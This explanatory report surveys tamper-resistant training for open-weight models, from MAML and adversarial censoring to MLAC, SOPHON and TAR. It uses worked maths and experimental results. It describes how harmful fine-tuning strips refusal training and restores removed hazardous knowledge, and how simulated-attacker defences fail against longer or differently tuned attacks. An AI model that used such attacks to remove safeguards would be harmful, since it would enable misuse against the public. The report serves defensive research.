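# Meta-learning objectives that keep wanted skills and block unwanted ones

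## What these training objectives are and where they came from

Some training schemes teach a neural network to do well on certain tasks, called *wanted tasks* in this report, and badly on others, called *blocked tasks*. In most of the work since 2022, the developer also wants the network to stay bad at a blocked task after someone else trains it further on that task. Different research groups have called this task blocking, non-fine-tunable learning or tamper-resistant training. Published examples of blocked tasks include guessing a person's gender from a written biography, generating fake faces and supplying knowledge useful for weapons.

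The central technique comes from meta-learning, which was developed for the opposite purpose, making networks quick to teach. The technique builds on a few ideas from ordinary training.

### Loss, gradient and fine-tuning

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Given an email, it might return a probability that the email is spam. To train it, a developer needs a *loss*, a single number that measures how wrong the network's answers are on a set of examples. The usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the right answer. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

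The *gradient* of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. Training consists of moving every parameter a small step against its entry and then doing it again, many thousands of times:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters together, $L$ for the loss and $\alpha$ for the size of the step.

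Developers of large models usually train them in two rounds. *Pretraining* uses a very large, general dataset and costs the most. *Fine-tuning* continues training the same network on a smaller, specific dataset. *SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how much pretraining helps. An image classifier pretrained on one set of photographs and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, classified 84.8% of test pictures correctly after 20 passes over the new data. A network that started from random parameters reached 62.7% after the same number of passes. Both honest users and attackers get this benefit from pretraining.

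Whether an attacker can fine-tune a model depends on who holds its parameters. A company that serves its model over the internet keeps the parameters, monitors how customers use the model and can cut a customer off. It loses those controls if it releases an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download, run and train further. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) reviewed other safeguards and found weaknesses in each. A licence needs a court willing to enforce it. A user can remove a filter that screens a model's images by deleting a few lines of code. Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, changes the parameters, but further fine-tuning can undo it. Somebody had already fine-tuned the open model GPT-J on posts from the message board 4chan and used it to post there. A restricted release doesn't help for long if the file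 leaks, as Meta's Llama did despite an application procedure. By then, techniques for shrinking models and training only small parts of them had also made fine-tuning possible on ordinary hardware.

### Training a starting point

*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) presented MAML, a method that aims to produce a network that can learn a new task from a handful of examples. MAML judges parameters by how well the network performs after some further training, whereas ordinary training judges them by how well it performs now. The method uses two nested loops.

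The *inner loop* is a rehearsal. The algorithm draws a task $i$ from a large collection, copies the current parameters $\theta$ and takes one or a few ordinary gradient steps on a few examples of that task. With a single step, the adapted copy is

$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_i(\theta)$$

The *outer loop* then measures the loss of the adapted copy on fresh examples of the same task, and changes the original $\theta$ so that this later loss comes down. Over all tasks the objective is

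$$\min_\theta \sum_i L_i(\theta_i') = \min_\theta \sum_i L_i\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_i(\theta)\big)$$

The objective has no separate term for the loss at $\theta$, so a starting point may be poor at every task in the collection as long as one step from it leads to good performance. To make the outer update, the algorithm computes how a small change in $\theta$ would alter the loss after the rehearsal. This quantity is the *meta-gradient*. Because the rehearsal consists of gradient steps, computing the meta-gradient involves differentiating through those steps.

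In the paper's simplest experiment, each task is a sine wave with its own height and horizontal shift, and the network has to predict the curve from a few points on it. Finn and colleagues compared MAML with plain pretraining on the same family of waves. The pretrained network could not recover the curve from five points, because different waves give contradictory answers for the same input, which left it no useful common pattern to start from. The MAML network could recover the curve even when all the points lay in one half of the range, so its starting point already encoded something like the general shape of a wave.

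In the same experiment, MAML trained the starting point for its performance after one rehearsed gradient step, but performance kept improving over further steps. This result matters more for later work, because anyone who wants a network to resist training would also like a short rehearsal to have a lasting effect. MAML does not guarantee this for resistance. Its user follows the training recipe that the developer rehearsed, whereas an attacker can choose a different one.

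### Turning the method round

Five years later Finn was one of the authors who reversed it. Mitchell, Henderson and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, a workshop paper that grew into the 2023 article of the same name, reasoned that if a starting point can encode quick learning it can also encode failure to learn. Stripped to one rehearsed step, and with $L_W$ for the loss on the wanted task and $L_B$ for the loss on the blocked task, the reversed objective looks like this:

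$$\min_\theta \; L_W(\theta) - \lambda\, L_B(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_B(\theta)$$

The inner loop now simulates an attacker by fine-tuning a copy of the network on the blocked task. The outer loop acts as the defender. Because of the minus sign, it updates $\theta$ so that the attacker ends up with a *high* loss. The term $L_W(\theta)$ preserves the wanted skill, because without it the easiest way to fail at the blocked task would be to fail at everything. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much blocking counts relative to keeping the wanted skill.

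Henderson and colleagues explain the hope behind this by comparing the loss to height on a landscape and training to walking downhill. An ordinary pretrained model tends to start where the path leads to the lowest valley for both tasks. The defender looks for a different starting point, from which the wanted task still has a clear way down but the blocked task ends in a shallow hollow. They concede that an attacker could climb out by resetting part of the network to random values. But that discards some of the expensive pretraining, and in the extreme case the attacker might as well have started from scratch.

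### Failing at release and failing after further training

Two aims are easily confused here. The first is that the network performs poorly on the blocked task when it is released, so that $L_B(\theta)$ is high. The second is that it still performs poorly after an attacker has fine-tuned it, so that $L_B(\phi(\theta))$ is high for whatever fine-tuning procedure $\phi$ the attacker chooses. Deng and colleagues call the first non-transferability and the second non-fine-tunability, and point out that the first is the case of the second where $\phi$ does nothing.

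Poor performance at release is easy to produce, and sometimes it takes no effort at all. The classifier that reached 84.8% on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning had scored 9.3% before it, slightly below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Nobody had blocked the task; the classifier had just not been trained on it. A low score at release is therefore very weak evidence about how well a model can perform after fine-tuning.

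Both of the main precursors aimed at failure at release.

### Adversarial censoring

Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, had fairness and privacy in mind. One of their problems was to predict from census records whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year without the prediction depending on gender. Deleting the gender column does not achieve this, since other columns give gender away. So they had one network, the encoder, turn each record into an internal code, a *representation*, and set three others to work on it. A decoder tries to rebuild the record from the representation, a predictor tries to guess the income, and an adversary tries to guess the gender. The training loss combines them:

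$$L = a\,C + b\,D + c\,E$$

$C$ is the decoder's error, $E$ is the predictor's error, and $D$ is high when the adversary does well. The weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ balance the three. The encoder is trained to lower $L$ and the adversary to raise it. In practice, training alternates between them, using a small batch of data for each. The adversary's parameters move to reduce its error, and the encoder's parameters move along the same gradient with the sign flipped, to increase that error. Without $C$ and $E$, the encoder could defeat any adversary by giving everybody the same representation, which would be useless.

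The encoder and adversary are hard to balance. Edwards and Storkey found that too strong an adversary leaves the encoder with hardly any gradient to follow, while too weak a one gives it an uninformative gradient. The result also depends on which adversary the encoder was trained against. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022), which builds on their method, warns that a stronger adversary might still find information that a weaker one missed.

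The main weakness of censoring against fine-tuning is that its adversary only reads the representation. That fits the setting Edwards and Storkey describe, in which one party makes the representations and another builds classifiers on top. With open weights, an attacker also has the encoder and can retrain it until it again passes on the clues to gender that remain in the biographies or census records. Mitchell and colleagues tested this on a very small language model, with recognising professions as the wanted task and recognising gender as the blocked one. They saw no effect of censoring on the accuracy an attacker reached after fine-tuning. The test covered only one model and one pair of tasks, but the result is what one would expect from the objective. Their own method, MLAC, in effect reduces to censoring when the rehearsed attack has zero steps.

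### Non-transferable learning

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Transferable Learning*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2022, came from yet another direction, the protection of models as commercial property. An owner might want a model to work on licensed data and fail on everything else. The method takes a *source domain*, the data on which the model should work, and an *auxiliary domain* on which it should not, and starts from a plain subtraction:

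$$L = L_S - \min(k,\; w\,L_A)$$

$L_S$ and $L_A$ are the losses on the source and auxiliary domains, $w$ is a weight (0.1 in the experiments) and $k$ is a cap (1.0). Without the cap, the optimiser could keep lowering the total by increasing $L_A$, which can grow without limit, while neglecting the source domain.

The authors saw a weakness in this version. A classifier has a lower part that extracts features from the image and an upper part that turns features into a label, and the subtraction might alter only the upper part. Somebody with a few labelled examples could then repair it. They therefore multiplied $L_A$ by a second term, which grows as the extracted features of the two domains move apart:

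$$L_{\mathrm{ntl}} = L_S - \min(k,\; w\,L_A\,L_{\mathrm{dis}})$$

$L_{\mathrm{dis}}$ is a capped measure of the distance between the two sets of features. At release, the method works very well on simple images. In the largest reported drop, the accuracy of a network trained on handwritten digits over varied backgrounds fell from 97.0% to 11.7% on plain handwritten digits, but only from 91.3% to 89.2% on its own domain.

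The distance term makes the upper part of the network harder to repair. But the formula describes only the network as released, so it doesn't cover an attacker who retrains the feature extractor too. Wang and colleagues tested their models against six methods for removing ownership marks, some of which involve fine-tuning, and the models withstood them. However, those attacks did not use correctly labelled examples from the blocked domain. Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025), in *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, found that this omission was common, with only three of the eleven methods they surveyed having come with a test against fine-tuning on the blocked domain.

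When Deng and colleagues ran that test on CIFAR-10, the non-transferable model started at 10.3% accuracy. One pass of fine-tuning all its parameters raised this to only 11.7%, compared with 42.8% for the untreated model, but it reached 72.5% after five passes and 84.4% after twenty, within half a point of the untreated model. Deng and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, and a later comparison by Hong and colleagues, using another network, another pair of image sets and a tenth of the training data, gave a different result. The best of four fine-tuning recipes raised the non-transferable model to only 37.8%, while a SOPHON model, which had been trained specifically to resist fine-tuning, rose to 72.9%. In the run that produced the 37.8%, accuracy on the wanted domain also fell from 83.9% to 23.9%, which looks more like general damage from retraining than a successful block.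 An objective that ignores later training can evidently produce a network that is hard to retrain, but it does not train for that effect, so the defender cannot rely on it.

### From 2022 to 2026

Work on making models fail at unwanted tasks even after further training starts with a 2022 workshop paper by Mitchell and colleagues, followed by a longer version in August 2023. SOPHON, for image models, dates from April 2024. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* introduced TAR, for large language models, in August 2024.

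*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) dates SEAM to 2025. In February 2026, the toolkit in *TamperBench* (2026) included Booster, T-Vaccine, SDD and CTRL alongside TAR. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), from May, cites AntiDote and Antibody, which appeared at ICLR 2026. In October 2026, *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026) extended the rehearsed attack to image protection in open-weight diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise.

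## Defining the skill to keep, the skill to block and the attacker

Before training, the developer has to choose datasets that represent the wanted and blocked tasks, decide what counts as doing badly on the blocked task, and specify how much the attacker can do. In the experiment on professions and gender by Mitchell and colleagues, both tasks used the same biographies, and doing badly meant doing no better than a network without pretraining. The attacker could try 50 fine-tuning runs with different settings and keep the best one.

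### What the attacker gains from the released model

Mitchell and colleagues consider a task blocked when an attacker would rather train from random parameters than from the released ones. They define one measure for attackers short of data and another for attackers short of computing power.

If the attacker has only $n$ examples of the blocked task, the measure is the improvement in performance that comes from starting with the released model:

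$$E_{\text{data}}^{n}(\theta) = \max_{f \in F} M\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_{f \in F} M\big(f(\theta_r, D_n)\big)$$

Here $D_n$ is the set of examples, $\theta_r$ is a random set of parameters for the same network, and $F$ is the collection of fine-tuning procedures the attacker can try. $M$ scores the result, and higher is better. Each maximum uses the best procedure for its starting point, because a random network often needs different settings from a pretrained one. The block would look worse than it is if the random network were badly tuned, and better than it is if the attack were badly tuned.

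Suppose, as an invented example, that the best attack on a blocked model reaches 62% accuracy with 100 examples, and a random network reaches 60% with the same examples. The gain is 2 percentage points. Without the block, the model would have reached 85%, a gain of 25 points, so the block has removed most, but not all, of the benefit of pretraining. The goal is a gain of zero or less.

When data are easy to get, this measure is of little use to the developer, because a randomly initialised network can learn the task too. Mitchell and colleagues found that such a network learned to recognise gender in biographies with over 90% accuracy from ten examples, so a pretrained model could do little better. They replaced all the pronouns with "they" and "their" so that pretraining would give an advantage worth blocking. Deng and colleagues had the same problem with pictures of digits, on which networks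 trained from scratch also reached high accuracy.

With plenty of data, the main thing pretraining saves the attacker is computation. The compute-cost measure therefore fixes a level of performance $p$ and counts the computation that the released model saves in reaching it:

$$E_{\text{compute}}^{p}(\theta) = C(F, \theta_r, p) - C(F, \theta, p)$$

$C$ is the compute needed to apply procedures from $F$ until one of them reaches $p$. It can be measured in training steps, arithmetic operations, hours or settings tried. If a random network needed 10,000 steps to reach 60% and the blocked model needed 9,000 (invented numbers again), the attacker would save 1,000 steps. The goal is again a saving of zero or less. Mitchell and colleagues tested only how much data the attacker needs and left compute to later work.

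### Why training from scratch is the ceiling

An attacker who holds the parameters can always discard them and train from scratch. So no change to the parameters can push the attacker's best result below what training from scratch would give with the same data and computing power. Deng and colleagues call training from scratch the attacker's worst case. If fine-tuning the protected model gives a result between training from scratch and fine-tuning the original model, they count that as a partial success for the attacker.

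The SOPHON results on CIFAR-10 illustrate this ceiling. After 20 training passes, a random network reached 62.7% accuracy, the original model 84.8% and the SOPHON model 15.2%. An attacker who saw 15.2% would start over with a random network and get 62.7%. The block therefore took away the 22.1 points that pretraining had added, which is the most it could have taken away. The attacker's gain, minus 47.5 points, overstates the protection.

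The result also depended on what the attacker tried. The 15.2% came from a single optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. With two others, Adadelta and Adam, and 50 passes instead of 20, the protected model reached 78.8% and 75.6%. Deng and colleagues put this at 10 to 13 points above training from scratch, for about ten times the effort. The attacker therefore gained accuracy from pretraining, but needed more computation to reach the accuracy levels that both starting points could reach. With Adadelta, training from scratch reached 59.7% in five passes, while the protected model needed twenty to reach 56.4%.

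*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) uses a similar baseline for a much weaker attacker, who freezes the network and trains only a linear layer on its features. The blocked task must be harder to learn from those features than from the raw input.

Few attackers can afford to pretrain a large language model from scratch, so a block could in principle take away nearly all of an attacker's ability to do the blocked task. But the attacker may have a better starting point than random weights. Mitchell and colleagues point out that restricting access to one model achieves little if an equally capable one is openly available, and the same applies to blocking a task in one model.

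### Three ways for a language model to be bad at a task

For an image classifier, being bad at a task just means low accuracy. A language model can fail to help with a harmful request because it refuses, lacks the knowledge or no longer works properly, and each of these causes must be measured separately.

Refusal is usually measured by the *attack success rate*, the percentage of harmful requests that an attacker gets the model to comply with. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* measures this rate after an attacker fine-tunes the model, using a fixed set of harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test suite. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with ordinary refusal training, complied with 14.7% of the requests before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning for ten passes over 541 conversations in which the assistant complied with harmful instructions, it complied with 72.5%, averaged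 over five versions of the attack.

Judging whether a defence worked requires a limit on how harmful the model can be after an attack. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) suggests using the harmfulness of the ordinary safety-trained model before any attack. The paper also mentions a weaker standard, that the defended model should end up less harmful than an undefended one after a successful attack, but does not regard meeting it as a real defence. In the experiment above, TAR ended at 63.9%, which meets the weaker standard (below 72.5%) but is far above the stronger standard's limit of 14.7%.

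A model that refuses to answer a question may still have the knowledge to answer it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy to measure that knowledge directly. It is a set of multiple-choice questions that specialists wrote at a cost of over 200,000 dollars. The first version had 4,157 questions. The current one has 3,668, which *ICCU* (2026), a paper on removing knowledge from models, breaks down into 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. The model's answer is whichever of the four letters it gives the highest probability, so it cannot lower its score just by refusing in words.

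The questions cover knowledge that leads up to the most dangerous facts, is closely related to them or forms part of them. They leave out the most dangerous facts themselves, since publishing those would help attackers. To check that the public questions are a good stand-in for the dangerous knowledge, Li and colleagues kept back 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after training to remove the knowledge. Li and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with a weapon. A high score shows less, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

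As with the image classifiers, a low score at release can be misleading. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of their treated models to look for knowledge that the answers did not reveal, and these classifiers did only slightly better than chance. But when the TAR researchers fine-tuned a model treated with RMU, another removal method from the same group, its biology score rose from 31.2% to an average of 64.9%, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model. The developer therefore needs the WMDP score both before and after an attack.

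The last meaning of "bad" is that the fine-tuned model no longer works. *A Few Steps Further* describes the attacker's goal as a model that complies with harmful requests and keeps its general capability, so a defence can succeed by preventing either. Testing this requires measuring general ability after the attack, for instance with MMLU, an exam of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. *TamperBench* counts an attack as successful only if compliance rises while general capability largely survives. In its experiments, some models looked harmful because they no longer refused, but they had become much less capable of giving practical help.

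### Which attacker the block should withstand

Deng and colleagues place few limits on their attacker, who may know that SOPHON protects the model, has examples of the blocked task and can use any fine-tuning strategy. To non-transferability and non-fine-tunability they add a third goal, intactness, which means that the protected model does about as well as the original on the wanted task. With $\theta_0$ for the original parameters and $\phi$ again for the attacker's procedure, intactness, non-transferability and non-fine-tunability are, in that order,

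$$L_W(\theta) \approx L_W(\theta_0), \qquad L_B(\theta) \gg L_B(\phi(\theta_0)), \qquad L_B(\phi(\theta)) \gg L_B(\phi(\theta_0))$$

As published, the last inequality has the protected model on both sides, evidently by mistake. The comparison here is with the original model after fine-tuning, which is an easier standard to meet than training from scratch. A protected model that reached 70% on CIFAR-10 would be well below the original's 84.8% but would still leave the attacker 7 points better off than a random start.

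*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* lets the attacker change the parameters freely, but only within a reasonable compute budget, such as 500 fine-tuning steps. The paper excludes anyone willing to spend a large share of the original pretraining cost, since that person could train an unprotected model, and it does not try to defend against cleverly written prompts. It scores the safeguard on safety after the attack and on general capability. Without the capability score, a developer could resist every attack by overwriting the parameters with noise.

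Rosati and colleagues call these two goals *strong resistance* and *weak resistance*. Strong resistance means harmfulness never passes the limit, however long the attacker trains. Weak resistance means passing it takes at least a certain number of steps, preferably more than the attacker can run. A claim that a defence holds for 500 steps is a claim of weak resistance. *Representation Noising* (2024), which builds on this framework, has the defender maximise the minimum number of steps that a successful attack needs. The minimum is the right quantity to maximise because an attacker will look for the quickest route.

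Weak resistance depends on guessing the attacker's training budget correctly. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) also assumes a fixed budget, though it lets the attacker control the fine-tuning settings. But the attacker chooses the budget after seeing the released model, as *A Few Steps Further* stresses. It cites Carlini and colleagues, who observed in research on deceptive inputs that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. A limit of 500 steps makes experiments comparable, but a real attacker can train for longer.

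The developer also has to make an assumption about the attacker's data. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) defines the defender's aim as a low attack success rate after fine-tuning on data the defender has never seen. Deng and colleagues simulate this by giving half of each blocked dataset to the defender and the other half to the attacker. This is a fairly mild test because both halves come from the same collection. Rosati and colleagues also propose a harder test, where the defender trains on one type of harm, such as toxic text, and the attacker fine-tunes on another, such as answers to harmful questions.

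### What the developer has to know in advance

All these definitions start from a harm that somebody has already identified. Mitchell and colleagues assume that the developer knows the harmful use and has data that approximate it, so their method doesn't deliberately block uses that nobody anticipated. Collecting the data can also harm the people who label it, and the resulting set of harmful examples is useful to attackers.

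The data may also be only indirectly related to the harm. To block knowledge useful for biological weapons, the TAR researchers used a language model to pick out 7,558 passages on cellular biology from a large text collection, and combined them with a set of synthetic biology texts. For cybersecurity, they used about 18,000 write-ups of hacking competitions. Training acts only on these texts, so the developer has to hope that the effect carries over to the dangerous knowledge.

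Mistakes in the wanted data also matter. After first publishing their results, the TAR researchers found that their dataset of wanted conversations contained a significant amount of blocked material. This made the models vulnerable to certain inputs, and the weakness disappeared after the researchers cleaned the data and retrained.

Someone must also decide what is harmful enough to block. Rosati and colleagues warn that a definition of harm can favour some groups over others. Mitchell and colleagues leave the choice to the developer's values, but note that many model licences already list forbidden uses. Even specialists can disagree about whether to block a whole field. The TAR researchers blocked chemistry knowledge, but Li and colleagues, who wrote chemistry questions for WMDP, did not try to remove it because they were unsure that the benefit outweighed the damage to general ability.

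Dangerous and harmless skills are hard to separate because they draw on much of the same knowledge. When Li and colleagues removed biology and cybersecurity knowledge from the open model Zephyr-7B, its WMDP biology score fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its overall MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But the model did much worse on MMLU's virology and computer security subjects, and it lost introductory material that students and security staff would want. An average over MMLU's 57 subjects can hide this kind of damage. TAR's reported average drop of 10.6 percentage points on wanted subjects doesn't include it, because the researchers didn't count MMLU subjects related to each blocked field as wanted.

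## Simulating the attacker during training

Once the developer has the datasets and a description of the attacker, they need to simulate that attacker during training. Mitchell and colleagues built the first algorithm that does this, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC).

### One training step of MLAC

MLAC treats the network as a large shared part and two small output layers called *heads*. The shared part, with parameters $\theta$, turns a text into a list of numbers called its *features*. The wanted head $v$ uses the features to answer the wanted task, and the blocked head $h$, which belongs to the simulated attacker, uses them to answer the blocked task.

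A training step goes like this:

1. The algorithm draws an *adaptation procedure*, which is a way of fine-tuning, from a collection $\tilde F$. This collection stands in for $F$, the procedures that a real attacker might try.
2. It draws a batch of wanted examples, several batches of blocked examples for the simulated attacker to train on, and one more batch of blocked examples for scoring.
3. It copies $\theta$ and $h$ and fine-tunes the copy on the blocked task for $K$ steps at learning rate $\alpha$. It keeps every intermediate version, from $(\theta_1, h_1)$ to $(\theta_K, h_K)$.
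4. It measures the blocked loss of each of these versions on the scoring batch and averages the $K$ results.
5. It measures the wanted loss of the original $\theta$ with the head $v$.
6. It changes $\theta$ to lower the wanted loss and raise the average blocked loss.
7. It changes $h$ and $\alpha$ to lower the average blocked loss, and $v$ to lower the wanted loss.

The algorithm then throws the fine-tuned copies away and starts again from the new $\theta$.

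The scoring batch is separate from the training batches because a copy that had only memorised its training batches would otherwise look as if it had learned the task. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (TAR) applies the same separation on a larger scale, using 80% of the blocked texts for simulated attacks and 20% for scoring.

The collection $\tilde F$ determines which attacks the training covers. MLAC uses a narrow collection of ordinary fine-tuning attacks with settings close to the best ones. TAR's collection for biology has six simulated attackers, which combine three kinds of training data with two learning rates and run for 64 steps each. Two of them begin with harmless text and switch to biology at a random point. A defence that only covered attacks starting on blocked data might miss these.

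Scoring all $K$ versions helps with blocking because an attacker can stop at any step and keep the best version. A high loss at step 16 offers little protection if the loss was low at step 4. Scoring every step may also make training more stable. *How to train your MAML* (2018) traced many of MAML's instabilities to scoring only the last step, which means the parameters at earlier steps receive a training signal only indirectly, through all the steps that follow. Scoring every step also gives them a direct signal. That paper's version gradually shifts the weight towards the last step during training, while MLAC weights all steps equally.

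### Why the attacker's head and learning rate are trained too

A simulated attack can fail simply because it is badly set up. If the blocked head started from random values each time, the first few fine-tuning steps would mostly fit the head. The blocked loss would stay high whatever the features contained, so the defender would learn little about whether the features help the attacker. A badly chosen learning rate causes a similar problem, because the updates either barely change the model or overshoot.

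For this reason MLAC trains $h$ and $\alpha$ on the attacker's side. Their updates use the loss *after* fine-tuning, so $h$ becomes a good starting head for an attack, and $\alpha$ becomes a learning rate that makes $K$ steps effective. Both carry over from one training step to the next, so the simulated attacker keeps adjusting as $\theta$ changes. MLAC also uses calibration, which rescales the attacker's outputs so that $\theta$ can't reach a high blocked loss merely by swapping the two labels.

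The simulated attacker is still weaker than the best possible one. Edwards and Storkey had already considered it unrealistic to train the adversary to its optimum before each change to the encoder, and MLAC likewise updates the attacker's head and learning rate only once for each update of $\theta$. Testing whether the resulting network resists a better attacker requires a separate attack after training.

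### The two-level objective

With plain gradient steps, and leaving out the random choice of procedure, MLAC's inner level is the attack:

$$(\theta_k, h_k) = (\theta_{k-1}, h_{k-1}) - \alpha \nabla L_B(\theta_{k-1}, h_{k-1}), \qquad (\theta_0, h_0) = (\theta, h)$$

The outer level is a contest over the result:

$$\min_{\theta,\,v}\;\max_{h,\,\alpha}\;\left[\,L_W(\theta, v) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_B(\theta_k, h_k)\right]$$

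The defender adjusts $\theta$ and $v$ to make the bracket small, which means a low wanted loss and a high blocked loss. The simulated attacker adjusts $h$ and $\alpha$ to make the bracket large by lowering the blocked loss. The blocking weight $\lambda$ from the simplified objective is 1 here. In practice, the algorithm doesn't solve the maximum exactly but takes small steps for both the defender and the attacker.

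*A Few Steps Further* places MLAC in a family it calls look-ahead defences, all of which have the form

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{the parameters after a simulated attack}$$

$L_{\text{align}}$ covers how the model should behave at release, and $R$ penalises what the developer does not want after the attack. For MLAC, $R$ is minus the average blocked loss. TAR also simulates several attack steps, while Booster simulates only one. These methods therefore train the model against an attack of limited length, and the formula does not constrain what happens beyond that length.

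The hard part of the outer update is computing the meta-gradient through all $K$ steps. If $\theta$ stands for all the parameters that the attacker trains, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta L_B(\theta_K) = (I - \alpha H_0)(I - \alpha H_1)\cdots(I - \alpha H_{K-1})\,\nabla L_B(\theta_K)$$

Here, $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_k$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the blocked loss at step $k$. $H_k$ describes the *curvature*, or how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. Each factor describes how one fine-tuning step shrinks, stretches or turns a small difference in the starting point. Mitchell and colleagues computed the full product using a software library for differentiating through training steps. Methods for large models often use a first-order approximation, which leaves the factors out.

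### An example with one parameter

A network with a single parameter $x$ shows what the objective does. Let the wanted and blocked losses be

$$L_W(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}x^2, \qquad L_B(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-1)^2$$

The wanted task has its lowest loss at $x = 0$ and the blocked task at $x = 1$. The attacker starts from the released $x$ and takes $k$ gradient steps on the blocked loss at a learning rate of 0.1. The gradient of the blocked loss is $x - 1$, so each step removes a tenth of the remaining distance to 1. After $k$ steps the distance is $0.9^k|x-1|$. The blocked loss is proportional to the square of this distance, so the attack multiplies it by $0.9^{2k}$.

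For simplicity, the defender scores only the last step and minimises

$$J(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 - \lambda\, 0.9^{2k}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}(x-1)^2$$

Writing $c$ for $\lambda\,0.9^{2k}$ and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$x - c\,(x-1) = 0, \qquad x^* = -\frac{c}{1-c}$$

With $k = 10$, the factor $0.9^{20}$ is about 0.122. A blocking weight of 4 makes $c$ about 0.486, and the best starting point moves from 0 to about $-0.95$, away from the blocked task's optimum.

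| | Without blocking | With blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Released parameter $x$ | 0 | −0.95 |
| Wanted loss | 0 | 0.448 |
| Blocked loss at release | 0.5 | 1.895 |
| Blocked loss after 10 attack steps | 0.061 | 0.230 |

The blocked loss after the attack is almost four times as high as before, but the attacker can make up the difference with about 6 extra steps. That number doesn't depend on the length of the attack, only on how far the defender has moved $x$. An attacker who was going to take 100 steps needs about 106. In Rosati and colleagues' terms, this is weak resistance.

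To double the delay to about 12 or 13 steps, the defender would have to move $x$ to about $-2.8$, which would raise the wanted loss from 0.448 to about 3.9.

A larger weight can also leave the objective without a minimum. The second derivative of $J$ is $1 - c$, so $J$ has a minimum only while $c$ is below 1. At exactly 1, the squared terms cancel to give $J(x) = x - \tfrac12$, which falls without limit as $x$ decreases. Above 1, $J$ curves downwards, so the defender can always lower $J$ by moving further away, while the wanted loss grows without limit. With ten simulated steps, $c$ reaches 1 when the weight is about 8.2.

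The optimum also depends on the length of the simulated attack. With the weight still at 4, there is no minimum with six steps, while the optimum is about $-10.8$ with seven and only $-0.06$ with twenty. After twenty steps the attack has nearly succeeded from almost any starting point, so the defender has little to gain by moving. If the defender averaged the loss over ten steps, as MLAC does, the limit on the weight would drop from 8.2 to about 2.7, because the early steps, where the blocked loss is still high, would dominate the average.

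The example also shows why the attacker's learning rate matters. At rate 1 instead of 0.1, the attacker reaches $x = 1$ in one step from any starting point, so the defender can't prevent it by choosing a different one. MLAC learns the attacker's rate during training, so the rate would reach 1, and the defender's best response would be to leave $x$ at 0.

All of this depends on both losses having constant curvature, which means the attacker can always reach $x = 1$ and the defender can only make the path longer. The curvature of a real network's loss varies, so the loss may have nearly flat regions, where gradient steps achieve little, or the shallow local minima that MLAC aims for. The example can't show how often such places exist or how well they stop an attacker who trains differently.

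### The experiment on biographies

Mitchell and colleagues tested MLAC on professions and gender using BERT-tiny, a very small version of the language model BERT. The biographies, with their pronouns made neutral, came from Bias in Bios, a labelled collection.

They divided the biographies into three parts and ran MLAC on one of them for 50,000 steps. A simulated real-world attacker then received a small sample from another part. The samples held 20, 50, 100 or 200 biographies, according to the chart labels in the 2022 version by Mitchell and colleagues. For each sample, an automatic search tried 50 fine-tuning runs, using earlier results to choose the next learning rate, batch size, maximum number of steps and set of frozen layers. The longest runs had 1,000 steps.

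Mitchell and colleagues used the last part of the data both to choose the attacker's best run and to measure its accuracy. This favoured the attacker, since an attacker with 20 labelled biographies would not normally have a much larger labelled set for comparing settings. They repeated the whole search with six random seeds and different samples. The repeats varied the attack, so the published uncertainty ranges reflect chance variation in the attacker's sample and settings. The ranges give little indication of whether a second run of MLAC would block the unwanted skill equally well.

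At all four sample sizes, the attacker reached nearly the same accuracy starting from the MLAC model as from a random network, so an attacker with little data gained almost nothing from the model's pretraining. Mitchell and colleagues published the results as curves on a scale from 55% to 80% accuracy, without a table, so the remaining difference is hard to measure exactly.

Earlier work gave reason to expect that adversarial censoring would have no visible effect in the same test. Elazar and Goldberg warned in 2018 that an adversary might recover the hidden information if it kept training after the encoder had stopped. *Adversarial Learning of Privacy-Preserving Text Representations for De-Identification of Medical Records* (2019) therefore treats continuing to train the adversary as a necessary test. *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (2019) presents a method for undoing censoring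 that made sensitive attributes considerably easier to infer from representations censored by adversarial training.

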